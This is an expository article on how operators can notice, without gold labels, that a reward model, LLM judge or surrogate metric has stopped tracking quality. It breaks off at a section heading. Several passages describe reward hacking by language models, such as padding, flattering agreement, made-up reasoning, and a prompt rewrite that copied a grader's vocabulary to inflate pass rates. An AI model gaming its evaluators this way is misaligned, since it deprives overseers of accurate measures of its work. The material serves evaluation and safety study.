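# How to notice, without gold labels, that an optimization target has stopped tracking quality

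## What a proxy is and how it comes apart from quality

A proxy is a measurable quantity that people optimize in place of the quality they actually want. A video site can't directly measure how much its users get out of what they watch, so it ranks videos by clicks or minutes watched. A chatbot developer can't have an expert review every answer its model writes during training, so it uses a second model to score them. This works as long as higher scores go with better outputs, but optimizing the score tends to weaken that link. This tendency is called Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart, and its popular wording is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

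Decoupling is the point after which raising the proxy score no longer improves quality. Quality may then stall or fall, while the proxy score can keep rising. How soon this happens depends partly on optimization pressure, meaning how hard someone selects or trains outputs for a high proxy score. Picking the best of ten thousand drafts applies much more pressure than picking the better of two, and a long training run also applies strong pressure.

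An inaccurate score can still be a good target. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) gives the simplest case, a proxy equal to quality plus a constant. This proxy ranks everything correctly even though every score is wrong, so optimizing it harder does no systematic harm. Wahi also reports a production case in which an automatic revision to a system's prompt raised its pass rate with an automated grader from 23.1% to 80.0%, because the new prompt copied vocabulary the grader rewarded. The system's job was to identify defects, and its precision at this did not change.

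### Why gold labels are so often missing

A gold label is a judgement of an output's true quality that people trust enough to treat as final. An operator who has gold labels for a system's current outputs can plot them alongside the proxy and see where the two diverge, but often no such labels exist.

Sometimes quality can't be measured until after a decision is due. A subscription service may want to know whether a redesign keeps customers for a year but have to decide after two weeks, so experimenters try to predict the long-term effect from a short-term surrogate. More often, measuring quality directly is too expensive. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) did without human labels in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* because of the cost, since detecting small differences in quality takes many comparisons. Even an automated grader can cost too much to run all the time. Yang, Guo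 and colleagues (2026) used two AI graders in *Rubric Dropout*. The stronger one cost twenty times as much as the weaker one, so they trained on the weaker grader's scores and used the stronger one only periodically.

Sometimes nobody can judge the output, as with much medical advice, which has no answer key. Human raters also make mistakes that a system can learn to cause. Gao and colleagues recall a robotic hand, trained on human feedback, that learned only to appear to grasp a ball. Many operators have gold labels for older outputs, but those labels cover what the system produced before optimization changed it.

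Surveys and return visits can serve as companion measures, which are imperfect measures of quality that an operator watches but does not optimize. They do not replace gold labels, because people return to a site out of habit as well as satisfaction, and the few who answer a survey may differ from the many who close it. A companion measure's errors should also be independent of the optimized proxy's errors, which is hard to achieve. *Goodhart Taxonomy* (Garrabrant, 2017) explains that with such independence, one can optimize the first proxy and use the second to get an estimate of quality that the optimization has not inflated.

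When developers train language models, the proxy is usually a reward model or a judge. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization* (Kim, Kang et al., 2025) describes a reward model as typically a pretrained language model with an added output layer that gives a score. People compare pairs of answers, and the reward model is trained to score the preferred answer above the other. Developers then train a chatbot to raise that score, or generate several answers and keep the one that scores highest. A judge is a language model given written instructions, often with a list of criteria, for grading another model's outputs. It needs no preference data of its own, but its grade depends on how it applies the criteria.

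### Four routes to failure

Garrabrant distinguished four mechanisms by which a proxy fails under optimization, and Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) expressed them in mathematical notation in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*. They write the goal as G and the proxy as M, and consider an operator who keeps only the options for which M reaches some threshold c. Raising c increases the optimization pressure.

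*Regressional* failure comes from noise in the proxy, because anyone who selects on an imperfect measure selects partly for its errors. Height helps in basketball, but a random seven-footer would probably lose to the best player, who is 6′3″ in Garrabrant's example. Gao and colleagues calculate the size of the effect when quality and noise are independent and normally distributed. An output whose proxy score is x above average then has an expected quality only x · Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(noise)) above average, which is x/2 if the variances are equal. The output with the highest score still has the highest expected quality, and selecting harder on the proxy continues to raise expected quality.

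That reassurance depends on large errors being rare. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) studies the same sum of goal and error when large errors are more common than under a normal distribution. If the error follows a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, the proxy and the goal become negatively correlated among the top proxy scores.

*Extremal* failure happens when optimization pushes outputs beyond the range in which the proxy was known to track quality. Height usually helps in basketball, but Robert Wadlow, the tallest person on record at 8′11″, needed leg braces to walk and would have struggled to play. Garrabrant also offers a geometric model in which quality and proxy are two correlated normal variables, limited to points inside a large circle around the average. Suppose we draw points at random and keep the one with the highest proxy value.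 As we draw more points, the selected point at first improves on both variables. With enough draws, it ends up at the edge of the circle along the proxy axis, where quality is back at its average, because the boundary rather than the correlation now determines which point is selected.

*Causal* failure happens when someone raises the proxy by some means other than improving quality. For example, a teacher who changes the marks in the grade book raises the class average without teaching the students anything. Garrabrant distinguishes this failure from the others by noting that it disappears when one only selects cases that already have a high proxy value, instead of intervening to create them.

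*Adversarial* failure requires another party with its own aims. Once scouts select on height, aspiring professionals have a reason to lie about theirs. Whether a failure is adversarial or causal depends on who acts. Manheim and Garrabrant note that the teacher with the grade book is an example of causal failure only if the teacher is also the one relying on the marks.

*Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* objects that the taxonomy's "adversarial" category is too broad to be of much use, and that the regressional one hardly seems to be what Goodhart's law was about. The second objection has some merit for someone trying to notice decoupling. Ordinary noise makes a proxy overstate quality, which hurts forecasts, but it never makes quality fall.

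### Gaming and drift

A proxy can also fail through passive drift, in which the world changes but the proxy doesn't, without anyone or any training process exploiting it. Gaming, in the broad sense, means that optimization has produced outputs that the proxy overrates, whether or not anyone intended it. A training procedure that keeps whatever scores well will accumulate shortcuts, which are features that raise the score without raising quality. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) lists padding, flattering agreement and made-up reasoning among the usual ones.

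Statisticians describe drift with two probabilities. *Evaluating and Combating the Impact of Concept Drift* (2026), a paper on phishing detection, distinguishes changes in P(x), the mix of inputs, from changes in P(y|x), how likely each outcome is for a given input. Either or both can change. For a news site, a wave of younger readers changes the mix. If the same readers start clicking headlines out of irritation rather than interest, the meaning of a click has changed.

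Google Flu Trends estimated doctor visits for flu from search queries. Starting in August 2011, its estimates were too high in 100 of 108 weeks, with no sign that anyone was trying to manipulate them. A likely cause was that Google had redesigned its search page to suggest further searches to people looking up flu or its symptoms, which changed how often they typed the queries the estimates relied on.

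*Handling Adversarial Concept Drift in Streaming Data* (2018) points out that most drift detectors assume the change is unrelated to the deployed model, whereas under attack the model's own decision rule shapes the change. An operator can partly separate drift from the effects of optimization by freezing the system. If the link between the proxy and companion measures keeps weakening while nothing is being trained, drift is the likely explanation. The check is imperfect because spammers, for example, keep adapting to a filter even when it is frozen.

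### The experiment of Gao, Schulman and Hilton

The best-known example of a proxy decoupling from quality comes from OpenAI's early work on reward models. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) found that as summaries were optimized more strongly against a reward model, human readers first liked them better and then liked them less, until the reward model's scores were anti-correlated with human preferences. Tracing that curve in detail would have required far more human labels than anyone wanted to pay for.

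Gao and colleagues avoided the expense by treating a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the gold standard. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the answer it scored higher as the preferred one. They used these labels to train smaller reward models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, to serve as proxies. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) explains that the proxies are smaller to imitate the real situation, in which human preferences are too complex for a finite network to capture. Gao and colleagues then optimized a language model against each proxy and scored the results with the gold model, whose scores were not used in the optimization.

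They applied pressure in two ways. One was reinforcement learning, which adjusts the language model itself. The other was best-of-n sampling, which leaves the model alone, generates n answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. In both cases they measured the distance travelled by the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far the distribution of answers has moved from where it started. For best-of-n it follows from n alone:

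KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

A choice among 1,000 answers comes to about 6 nats (the natural-log unit of information), and a choice among 60,000 to about 10.

The gold score rose, peaked and fell, while the proxy score kept going up. With d for the square root of the KL divergence, two short formulas fitted the gold curves:

best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

Here α sets how steeply quality rises at first, and β sets how strongly the curve bends downward. For best-of-n, quality peaks at d = α/(2β) and is back to its starting level by d = α/β. For reinforcement learning, the peak is at d = e^(α/β − 1). Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

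"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" uses the four routes to interpret the two coefficients. With normal noise alone, the gold score would have kept rising, so something else must make it turn down. The paper suggests that extremal failure may be the cause. For example, if longer answers were always better in the reward model's training data, the model will keep rewarding length after it stops helping. The ordinary noise appears as the difference between the proxy's slope and α. Larger reward models had smaller values of β. More preference data also helped, though reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons barely did better than chance. With a larger language model, the proxy and gold scores did not diverge noticeably sooner.

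These results came from models of the GPT-3 generation, and the "truth" was itself a reward model. Gao and colleagues say that their setup leaves out any mismatch between labels and what people really want. The same pattern has nonetheless appeared with current methods. Yang and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model on medical questions, using a weaker judge as the proxy, and had a stronger judge from another company grade the same answers every 20 steps. The stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the weaker judge's score kept rising to 72%. The stronger judge isn't a gold label either, but a fixed bias would only shift its whole curve up or down, so it could not make its score fall while the other rose.

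### Why the proxy line does not show the peak

In ordinary practice, an operator sees only the proxy score, which keeps rising. In the experiments of Gao and colleagues, it eventually grew roughly in proportion to d, and nothing in the curve marked the point where the gold score began to fall. That point depends on the gold curve's β, which can be estimated only from gold scores. Validating on held-out prompts does not help, because the same proxy scores them. *Lecture 9* of the RLHF Book, a textbook on training with human feedback, treats this as a problem of measurement rather than generalization, because the run looks healthy throughout.

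A stopping point from someone else's experiment is only a rough guide. Reinforcement learning uses far more KL divergence than best-of-n for the same improvement, so a KL limit from one method would mislead an operator using the other. The point where quality peaks also depends on the reward model's size and training data. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) measured the effect of data with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and found that the best attainable gain grew like √log M, where M is the number of preference comparisons. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises √log M by only about 40%. Their theory suggests letting the KL limit grow with log M, but they still needed gold scores to find each peak.

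The operator also cannot assume that true quality has a peak. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) prove in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* that, for a broad class of selection methods including best-of-n, true quality changes direction at most once as optimization pressure grows. It may improve throughout, rise and then fall, fall and then rise, or worsen throughout. The proxy rises in all four cases, so the operator cannot tell from the proxy's rise which one applies. HedgeTune, the paper's procedure for finding the best setting, takes a set of true rewards as input.

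## What can and cannot be known without gold labels

An operator who cannot tell from one proxy's curve where quality starts to fall cannot, in general, find out by adding evaluators. Afrin and Shihab (2026) prove this in a few lines of algebra in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*. If all the evaluators make the same mistake, their scores alone cannot reveal it, however many evaluators there are.

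### The proof

Take one prompt and a set of candidate answers, with the judges' scores already on a common scale. Write judge j's score for answer a as

r_j(a) = q(a) + b_j + e_j(a)

Here q(a) is the answer's true quality, which does not depend on the judge. The offset b_j is judge j's general leniency on this prompt, which is the same for every answer. The error e_j(a) is how much judge j still overrates or underrates answer a after subtracting the offset. Each judge's errors average zero over the candidates because the offset includes any nonzero average.

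Now choose any quantity h(a) that varies between answers and averages zero over the candidates. Imagine a second world in which the true quality is q(a) + h(a) and every judge's error is e_j(a) − h(a). The score in that world is

q(a) + h(a) + b_j + e_j(a) − h(a) = r_j(a)

So every judge gives every answer the same score in both worlds, and the errors still average zero. Averages, spreads and correlations between judges depend only on the scores, so they are also the same. True quality differs by h, which could have been almost anything.

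Here is a case with three judges and two answers, A and B, where h is −4 for A and +4 for B.

| | Score for A | Score for B | Offset | Errors in World 1 (A, B) | Errors in World 2 (A, B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | 7 | 3 | 0 | 0, 0 | +4, −4 |
| Judge 2 | 9 | 3 | +1 | +1, −1 | +5, −5 |
| Judge 3 | 5 | 3 | −1 | −1, +1 | +3, −3 |
| **True quality** | | | | **7, 3** | **3, 7** |

In World 1, the judges are roughly right, and A is the better answer. In World 2, B is better, but all three judges overrate A by 3 to 5 points and underrate B by as much, perhaps because A contains a shortcut that they all reward. An operator who keeps the higher-scoring answer picks A in both worlds. A fourth judge wouldn't help, because its scores would fit either world if we assumed a suitable error.

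The same arithmetic applies to a whole training run. Every judge's score can keep rising while quality falls, if an error shared by all the judges grows faster than quality drops.

World 2 requires three judges to make nearly the same large mistake. For answers drawn at random, that is a decent reason to bet on World 1. But the bet assumes that the judges rarely share large mistakes, and that assumption doesn't come from the scores. It is weakest under strong optimization pressure, because a search for answers that all the judges rate highly tends to find answers they all overrate.

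Disagreement is more informative than agreement. *Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts And Its Role In AI Safety* (Corrada-Emmanuel, 2025) points out that two experts who disagree can't both be fully correct, whereas complete agreement rules nothing out.

### Subtracting a known bias

A natural response is to name the shortcut and correct for it. If judges favour elaborate answers, an operator could estimate how strongly they do and subtract that amount. Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?*, show that the same algebra gets in the way. They study judges that compare answers in pairs, using a standard model in which the chance of preferring answer a to answer b depends on

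θ_a − θ_b + c(x_a − x_b) + κ

where θ is quality, x records whether an answer is elaborate, c is the judge's bias towards elaboration and κ is its bias towards whichever answer comes first. Add some amount δ to the quality of every elaborate answer and subtract δ from c, and every predicted comparison stays the same.

Xu and colleagues also measured how much evidence real comparisons contain about c. They found 0.0000 nats in each of 48 sets of verdicts from four judges, and using 26 times as many comparisons did not change the result.

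Software that fits this model will still print an estimate of c, but the estimate depends on the model's starting assumption that quality and elaboration are uncorrelated. The correction helps when that assumption is about right. On SummEval, a collection of machine-written summaries with human ratings, however, longer summaries tended to be better, and the method recovered 43% of the best summaries with a length correction, compared with 52% without it. In simulations, the correction became harmful once the correlation between quality and elaboration passed a threshold between 0.22 and 0.60, depending on the set-up.

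The position bias κ does not have this problem, because a judge can see the same two answers in both orders. The quality of the answers stays fixed, so any change in the verdict comes from position or random noise. Xu and colleagues applied this idea to elaboration by writing the same content twice, once tersely and once with empty padding. The evidence about c then rose from 10.8 nats with 8 pieces of content to 172.7 with 40. This works because they made sure the padding added nothing. If a longer version explained something better, the same calculation would count the improvement as bias.

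*CARE* (Zhao, Shin and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that doesn't require naming the shortcut in advance. It separates the correlations between judges' scores into several hidden factors, one of which should be quality and the others shared biases. Across 12 benchmarks, the method reduced error by up to 26.8% compared with existing ways of combining judges. By default, it treats the factor behind the largest shared variation in the scores as quality. This seems reasonable for ordinary outputs but riskier late in optimization, when most outputs may be about equally good and differ mainly in how much they exploit a shortcut. Zhao and colleagues suggest using a small set of human ratings to identify the quality factor when the default is in doubt.

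### The same limit for classifiers

Machine-learning researchers met a version of this problem earlier with classifiers, models that sort inputs into categories. An operator has labelled data from the past and unlabelled data from the present, and wants to know how accurate the classifier is now. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) proves that estimating this accuracy is impossible for an arbitrary classifier without assumptions that determine exactly how labels now depend on inputs.

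Suppose a clinic uses a crude rule that a patient who coughs is ill. In the old data half the patients were ill, and 90% of the ill and 30% of the healthy coughed, so the rule was wrong for 20% of patients. This month the clinic has no diagnoses yet, but it can see that the share of patients who cough has gone from 60% to 78%. There are two simple explanations:

- *The illness has spread but its symptoms are the same.* Then 80% of patients are now ill, and the rule's error rate has fallen to 14%. Statisticians call this label shift.
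- *More people cough, but a cough means what it did before.* Then 75% of those who cough are ill, as in the old data, and the error rate has risen to about 22%. This is covariate shift.

The unlabelled data fit both equally well, and the two explanations disagree even about whether the rule got better or worse.

The general proof works the same way. If two different rules for assigning labels both fit everything the operator has seen, they must differ on some inputs. A classifier that picks, on each of those inputs, a label that is less likely under the first rule than under the second will make more errors if the first rule holds. The operator therefore can't know the classifier's accuracy without evidence that excludes one of the rules.

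Label-free estimates can still be useful. Garg and colleagues propose one that sets a confidence threshold so that the share of old examples below it equals the classifier's error rate on those examples. The share of new examples below the same threshold is then the estimated error rate on the new data. Their estimates were two to four times as accurate as those of earlier methods on a range of image and text datasets, though the theorem guarantees that the method will fail under some kinds of shift. *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (2025) bases an alarm on disagreement between models, and its guarantees also depend on assumptions about how the data have changed.

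### What each warning sign assumes

Without gold labels, any sign of decoupling therefore needs an assumption to connect it to quality. The table gives the main assumption for each kind of sign.

| Sign | Assumption | What failure looks like |
|---|---|---|
| Surrogates, and alarms tuned on earlier training runs | A past relationship still holds | The forecast looks as precise as ever, but the long-term outcome does not follow |
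| Companion measures | Measures that normally move together separate only when quality changes | One cause, such as a burst of notifications, raises clicks and return visits together while quality falls; or a reworded survey separates them for no important reason |
| Disagreement between evaluators | Evaluators err independently | All of them overrate the same bad output, so agreement is high and no alarm sounds |
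| Perturbation tests | Irrelevant changes should not move the score | The score stays put under every edit, including edits that damage the output; or the "irrelevant" edit changed quality after all |
| Similarity to earlier outputs | Good outputs resemble trusted earlier ones | A better but unfamiliar style sets off the alarm, while a familiar style with worse content does not |

Some of these failures are hard to spot even for someone looking for them, including those that come from relying on a previously measured relationship. Operators often measure a judge's error rates on labelled examples and use them to correct its later grades. If they apply one set of error rates to two models on which the judge errs differently, the corrected comparison can favour the wrong model with high apparent confidence. Fiedler (2026) describes this problem in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*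 and found such a reversal in real data from MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of exam questions.

Independence is also hard to check without gold labels. Medical statisticians often estimate the accuracy of several diagnostic tests without a gold standard, using only how often the tests agree and assuming that they err independently. Okkaoglu, Welton and Jones (2024), in *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models*, simulated four tests, two of which tended to make the same errors on ill patients, and ran the usual checks for violations of independence. The most sensitive check detected a violation in 74.3% of datasets, but it flagged the pair with shared errors only 12.1% of the time and the other two tests 64.9% of the time.

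The statistical model usually accounted for the extra agreement between the two tests with correlated errors by overestimating the accuracy of both, so the misfit appeared elsewhere. The checks found the right pair in some settings where the other tests were much more accurate. An operator with a panel of judges can't count on that, and could give more weight to the two judges that make the same mistakes.

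A perturbation test that uses only harmless edits can't show how often a judge misses changes that matter. In *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked seven judges whether scientific claims went beyond their evidence, then edited the claims. They adjusted the judges' cut-offs so that all were similarly steady under harmless edits, and the judges kept the same verdict after 94.5% of those. When an edit changed the correct verdict, the judges changed theirs only 31.9% of the time. A judge that always returned the same verdict would be perfectly steady, and Chen and colleagues prove that steadiness places no limit on how many real changes a judge misses.

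The size of a change is a poor guide to how much harm it does. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) gives an example from data pipelines. A fault that blanks out a whole group of input columns might barely affect a model, while a short delay in updating one other input may degrade it badly.

### Anchors

The alternative to assuming more about the evaluators is to use an anchor, a source of evidence about quality from outside the group being examined. An anchor could be an expert's rating, a program that checks the final answer to a math problem, or a judge that played no part in the optimization. But most anchors are noisy, and Afrin and Shihab show that a single anchor's noise can't be distinguished from an error that all the judges share.

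Suppose the anchor's value is quality plus some noise η. If the operator estimates judge j's error, e_j, by subtracting the anchor's value and the judge's offset from each score, the result is e_j − η. The same η appears in every judge's estimated error, so even judges with independent errors will seem to share one. The disagreement between judges is unchanged, because η cancels when one judge's estimated error is subtracted from another's.

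A second anchor removes the contamination if its noise is independent of the first anchor's noise and of the judges' errors. Write ē for the average of the judges' errors. The operator computes it relative to each anchor and averages the product of the two results:

average of (ē − η₁)(ē − η₂) = Var(ē) − average(ēη₁) − average(ēη₂) + average(η₁η₂)

If the errors are independent and average zero, the last three terms vanish, leaving only the true variance. In a simulation by Afrin and Shihab, the true variance was 0.625. With one anchor, the estimate rose from 0.871 to 1.626 as they made the anchor noisier, while with two anchors it stayed at about 0.62.

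Anchors that are not independent can bias the equation's result in either direction. If the anchors share mistakes with each other but not with the judges, the last term is positive and the judges look worse than they are. If the anchors share the judges' mistakes, the two subtracted terms grow and the judges look better. An anchor with exactly the same errors as the judges would make them appear flawless. Sharing the judges' mistakes is the more dangerous case, and a held-out language model trained on similar data could plausibly do so.

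Real anchors may be far from independent. Afrin and Shihab had two reward models from different model families score the same answers. The rank correlation between their scores was 0.42 on grade-school mathematics problems and −0.21 on open-ended prompts. If each anchor were quality plus noise, with the noise independent of quality and of the other anchor's noise, the true correlation could not be negative. So on open-ended prompts, where operators most need an anchor, at least one of the two was probably measuring something other than quality plus independent noise. Afrin and Shihab treat the comparison as a check on how much the choice of anchor matters, and they confirmed the two-anchor method only in simulation.

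An anchor can also lose its independence by sharing a data source with the system it checks. *Distilling deep optical flow stereo methods to retrieve dense three-dimensional wind fields* (2026) describes a system that estimates winds from satellite images and is trained partly on weather-balloon readings. One of the references used to evaluate it, a reconstruction of past weather called ERA5, also uses balloon readings. The paper warns that ERA5 is not statistically independent, so agreement between the two is weaker evidence than it looks.

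A few trusted labels can be more useful than another learned judge. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) uses a small labelled sample to correct the bias in a model's predictions on a much larger unlabelled sample, because the assumptions behind purely label-free monitoring are difficult to validate. How many labels an operator needs depends heavily on the question. Xu and colleagues needed only to decide whether to apply their correction for elaboration, and they applied it when the corrected ranking agreed with some trusted comparisons at least as well as the original did. With ten or more trusted comparisons, this rule never applied a harmful correction in 6,000 trial decisions, but even with 40 it applied a helpful correction only 59% of the time.

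A guarantee about shared error requires far more data. Afrin and Shihab tried to compute one for mathematics problems, where checking the final answer gives an exact anchor. With 80 problems, they had to allow a margin of about 0.61 for sampling error, while the typical estimated variance was 0.017. None of their 855 bounds was tighter than the limits of the scoring scale, and they calculate that a useful bound would require about 100,000 pairs of answers.

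## Surrogate metrics in online experiments

Online platforms usually have to decide whether to adopt a change before they can measure its long-term effect. In an A/B test, a platform gives a new version of its product to a random group of users (the treatment group) and leaves the others on the old version (the control group). Because the groups are random, any difference between them that is too large to be luck must come from the change.

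*Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) collects what practitioners know about predicting long-term effects, from a workshop of 26 experts from 15 platforms and four universities. Platforms with more than 10 million monthly users run at least 10,000 tests a year, and some run more than 100,000. A typical test lasts between three days and three months. Teams therefore use surrogates, such as clicks or return visits in the first week, in place of the long-term outcome, which the industry calls the north star.

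A single test puts little optimization pressure on the surrogate, but a platform applies a lot when it launches thousands of changes because each one raised the surrogate.

### Prentice's criterion and the surrogate index

Surrogates came to the technology industry from medicine, where researchers have used counts of a type of white blood cell to stand in for deaths from AIDS. In 1989 the statistician Ross Prentice proposed a condition for when such a substitution is safe. Write A for the treatment, S for the surrogate, Y for the long-term outcome and X for what was known about each person beforehand. Prentice's criterion is that

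Y is independent of A, given S and X

In other words, once we know someone's surrogate value and background, learning whether they got the treatment doesn't help us predict their outcome.

A single short-term measure rarely meets this condition, so Susan Athey, Raj Chetty, Guido Imbens and Hyunseung Kang proposed combining many of them into a surrogate index. A team takes records of past users whose long-term outcome is known, fits a model that predicts the outcome from early behaviour, μ(S, X) = E[Y | S, X], and applies it to every user in the new test. The estimated long-term effect is the average prediction in the treatment group minus the average prediction in the control group.

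As *The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) sets out, this gives the right answer under three assumptions. One is random assignment, which the A/B test provides. The other two are harder to guarantee:

- *Surrogacy* is Prentice's criterion, applied to the new test.
- *Comparability* requires that people with the same S and X have the same distribution of outcomes in the historical data as in the new test.

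*Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) explains what surrogacy and comparability mean for a subscription business that offers price discounts. Surrogacy holds if discounts affect later retention and revenue only through things the business can already see, such as how much content subscribers consume and how much they pay in the short term. Comparability holds if a given level of early consumption and spending predicts the same later retention and revenue as it used to.

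*Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) warns that surrogacy can fail even when the whole effect passes through the surrogate, if something unmeasured influences both the surrogate and the outcome. Chen (2026), in *When Do Surrogate Metrics Work?*, gives a minimal example. Let T be 1 for treated users and 0 for the rest, and let U be a hidden trait such as free time. Suppose engagement is S = T + U and retention is Y = S + U. The treatment works only by raising engagement, and it raises retention by exactly 1. Among untreated users, S = U and so Y = 2S. A model fitted to their records therefore predicts a treatment effect of 2, twice the true effect, because its coefficient on engagement also includes the effect of free time.

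### Surrogates with the wrong sign

A change can also move a surrogate and the long-term outcome in opposite directions, which statisticians call the surrogate paradox. This can happen even when raising the surrogate never harms anyone. Suppose half of a news app's users are casual readers and half are regulars. Sensational headlines add 3 clicks a day for casual readers, whose retention doesn't depend on clicks. Regulars click once less a day, which lowers their retention by 2 points. Average clicks rise by 1 while average retention falls by 1 point.

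Perhaps more often, a surrogate predicts a benefit that doesn't occur. Suppose an app's past tests show that retention rises by 0.5 points for each one-point rise in week-one engagement. A team then tests a weekly notification that raises engagement by 4 points, so the surrogate index predicts that retention will rise by 2 points. But people open the app when their phone buzzes, glance at it and leave, and retention doesn't change.

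| | Control group | Notification group |
|---|---|---|
| Week-one engagement | 40 | 44 |
| Retention predicted by the index | 60 | 62 |
| Actual retention | 60 | 60 |

Surrogacy is the assumption that failed. In the control group, users with an engagement score of 44 have a retention of 62, but users who needed a notification to reach 44 have a retention of 60. Knowing whether a user got the notification therefore improves the prediction of retention even when engagement is already known, which violates Prentice's criterion.

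Comparability may also have broken, depending on how it is stated. *Many Hands Make Light Work* (Hartog, Lei and colleagues, 2026) states it as a condition on untreated users, and it still holds in that form because nothing has changed for those users. But the 0.5 in this example came from past tests, and using it for a new test assumes that the new change works the same way as the old ones. If the earlier changes raised engagement by making the app more useful, that assumption fails for the notification. A participant in Sigerson and colleagues' workshop gave almost this example, sending notifications every seven days to lift a seven-day metric, and called it metric gaming.

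Comparability can fail without any gaming. Chen simulated an index built when each point of the surrogate added 0.5 to the long-term outcome, then applied it after that value had drifted to 0.7. Although the treatment still worked only through the surrogate, the index's 95% confidence intervals contained the true effect just 31% of the time. The new test's short-term data would not have revealed the problem, because an index predicts averages with little noise and so produces narrow intervals whether or not its assumptions hold.

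### Checks before any outcome matures

A team can still look for warning signs while it waits. Some are well-defined calculations that researchers have tried on real data, though usually for a different purpose. Others are closer to common sense.

A surrogate calibrated on past tests is most trustworthy for new tests that resemble them. Hartog and colleagues measured this resemblance using 196 experiments at the delivery company DoorDash. They described each test by its effect on each day from day 6 to day 19 and rescaled these 14 numbers so that only the shape of the series mattered. They then calculated the straight-line distance between the new test and each old one, and predicted the new test's effect at day 55 from the closest old tests. The relationship between early and late effects differed significantly between near and distant tests in roughly 77% of about 1,000 comparisons.

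Hartog and colleagues used these distances to improve predictions and did not test them as an alarm. To build one, a team could record how far each past test lies from, say, its tenth-nearest neighbour, and flag a new test whose distance exceeds 95% of those. The team should also compare the raw sizes of the effects, because rescaling would hide that a notification had moved engagement by 4 points when no earlier change had moved it by more than 1. Sigerson and colleagues point out that teams tend to stop tests early when the effects are very large, especially when they are obviously bad. The archive may therefore have gaps, and a new test can look unusual only because similar ones were stopped early.

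Another check is to build several indices from different proxies. If two indices both satisfy the assumptions, they should predict the same long-term effect, apart from noise. A team could fit one to app opens and another to reading time, then apply both to the new test. It can estimate the standard error of the gap between their predictions by resampling the test's users with replacement several hundred times and measuring how much the gap varies. A gap of more than about two standard errors suggests that at least one index is wrong. For the notification, an index based on opens would predict +2, while one based on reading time might predict almost nothing. But an index based on return visits would probably predict about the same effect as the one based on opens, because the notification inflates both opens and return visits.

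Chen comes closest to a trial of this check, using a version that is more powerful because it includes some real outcomes. Users join most experiments gradually, so the earliest users' long-term outcomes are often known by the time the team has to decide. Chen compared the surrogate index with an estimator called PPI++, which uses those known outcomes to correct the prediction model's errors, and tested whether the two differed by more than chance. In one simulation with 10,000 users and known outcomes for a fifth of them, 20% of the treatment's effect bypassed the surrogate. The index's 95% intervals then contained the true effect only 68% of the time, but the test detected a problem in just 13.6% of datasets.

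Chen calls this blind spot the detection-damage gap. With 10,000 users, it included cases where 9% to 37% of the effect bypassed the surrogate. With 100,000 users, the range was 3% to 16%. More data make small violations easier to detect, but they also narrow the index's intervals, so smaller violations can make the intervals miss the true effect. The test did better with gross failures, and it detected the problem every time in a design where the index had the wrong sign.

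The test also had mixed results on real data. In an email marketing experiment with 64,000 customers, the index underestimated the effect on purchases by about 25%, but the test flagged the problem in only 11% of random splits of the data. In an advertising experiment with 14 million users, the test detected a similar violation. A team with two surrogate indices and no matured outcomes has even less evidence for detecting such a violation.

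Averages can also hide groups of users for whom the surrogate points the wrong way. Amudala (2026), in *PROXIMA*, proposes measuring this with a fragility rate:

fragility = (number of segments where the proxy's effect has the opposite sign to the overall long-term effect) / (number of segments)

The count covers all segments in all past tests. PROXIMA combines the result with two other measures: the correlation between proxy and long-term effects, and the share of tests in which their signs agree. All three require past tests with known long-term outcomes. For a new test, a team could instead count the segments where the proxy effect is in the opposite direction from the overall proxy effect, but this is a different measure, and Amudala did not evaluate it.

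The evidence for PROXIMA comes from 80 simulated tests, 50 of them random slices of a single advertising experiment and 30 based on video recommendation data. Fragility was 13% in the advertising data and 68% in the recommendation data, yet deciding by the best proxy gave the right answer in 100% and 97% of tests, respectively. A team that launched every change without looking at any data would have been right just as often, because the long-term effect was positive in all 50 advertising tests and 29 of the 30 recommendation tests. PROXIMA also chose the same proxy as selecting by correlation alone would have given.

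Some segments will flip by chance, and the method doesn't correct for this. If the true effect in each of 12 segments is as large as its standard error, about two will show the wrong sign on average. A team should therefore look for flips that are convincing on their own or that recur in the same segment across tests. Looking for flips won't catch the weekly notification if it raises engagement in every segment.

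Finally, a team can plot the effect by day since each user first saw the change. People often try a new button because it is new, so an effect that shrinks daily is a reason to distrust a forecast based on the first week. A simple approach is to fit a curve that decays toward a constant and check whether the constant is clearly above zero. Most of the experts Sigerson and colleagues consulted agreed that such novelty effects are common but disagreed about how often they change a decision. When Pinterest added notification badges, for example, the effect on daily users fell from 7% to 2.5% but stayed positive.

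Effects can also grow over time. On social media, changes to content ranking can take about a month to reach half of their long-run effect on daily users. If the effect approaches its long-run level exponentially, it reaches only about 15% of that level in a seven-day test. A two-week test of a weekly notification shows two equal bumps and no sign of fading.

### Why correlations across past tests mislead

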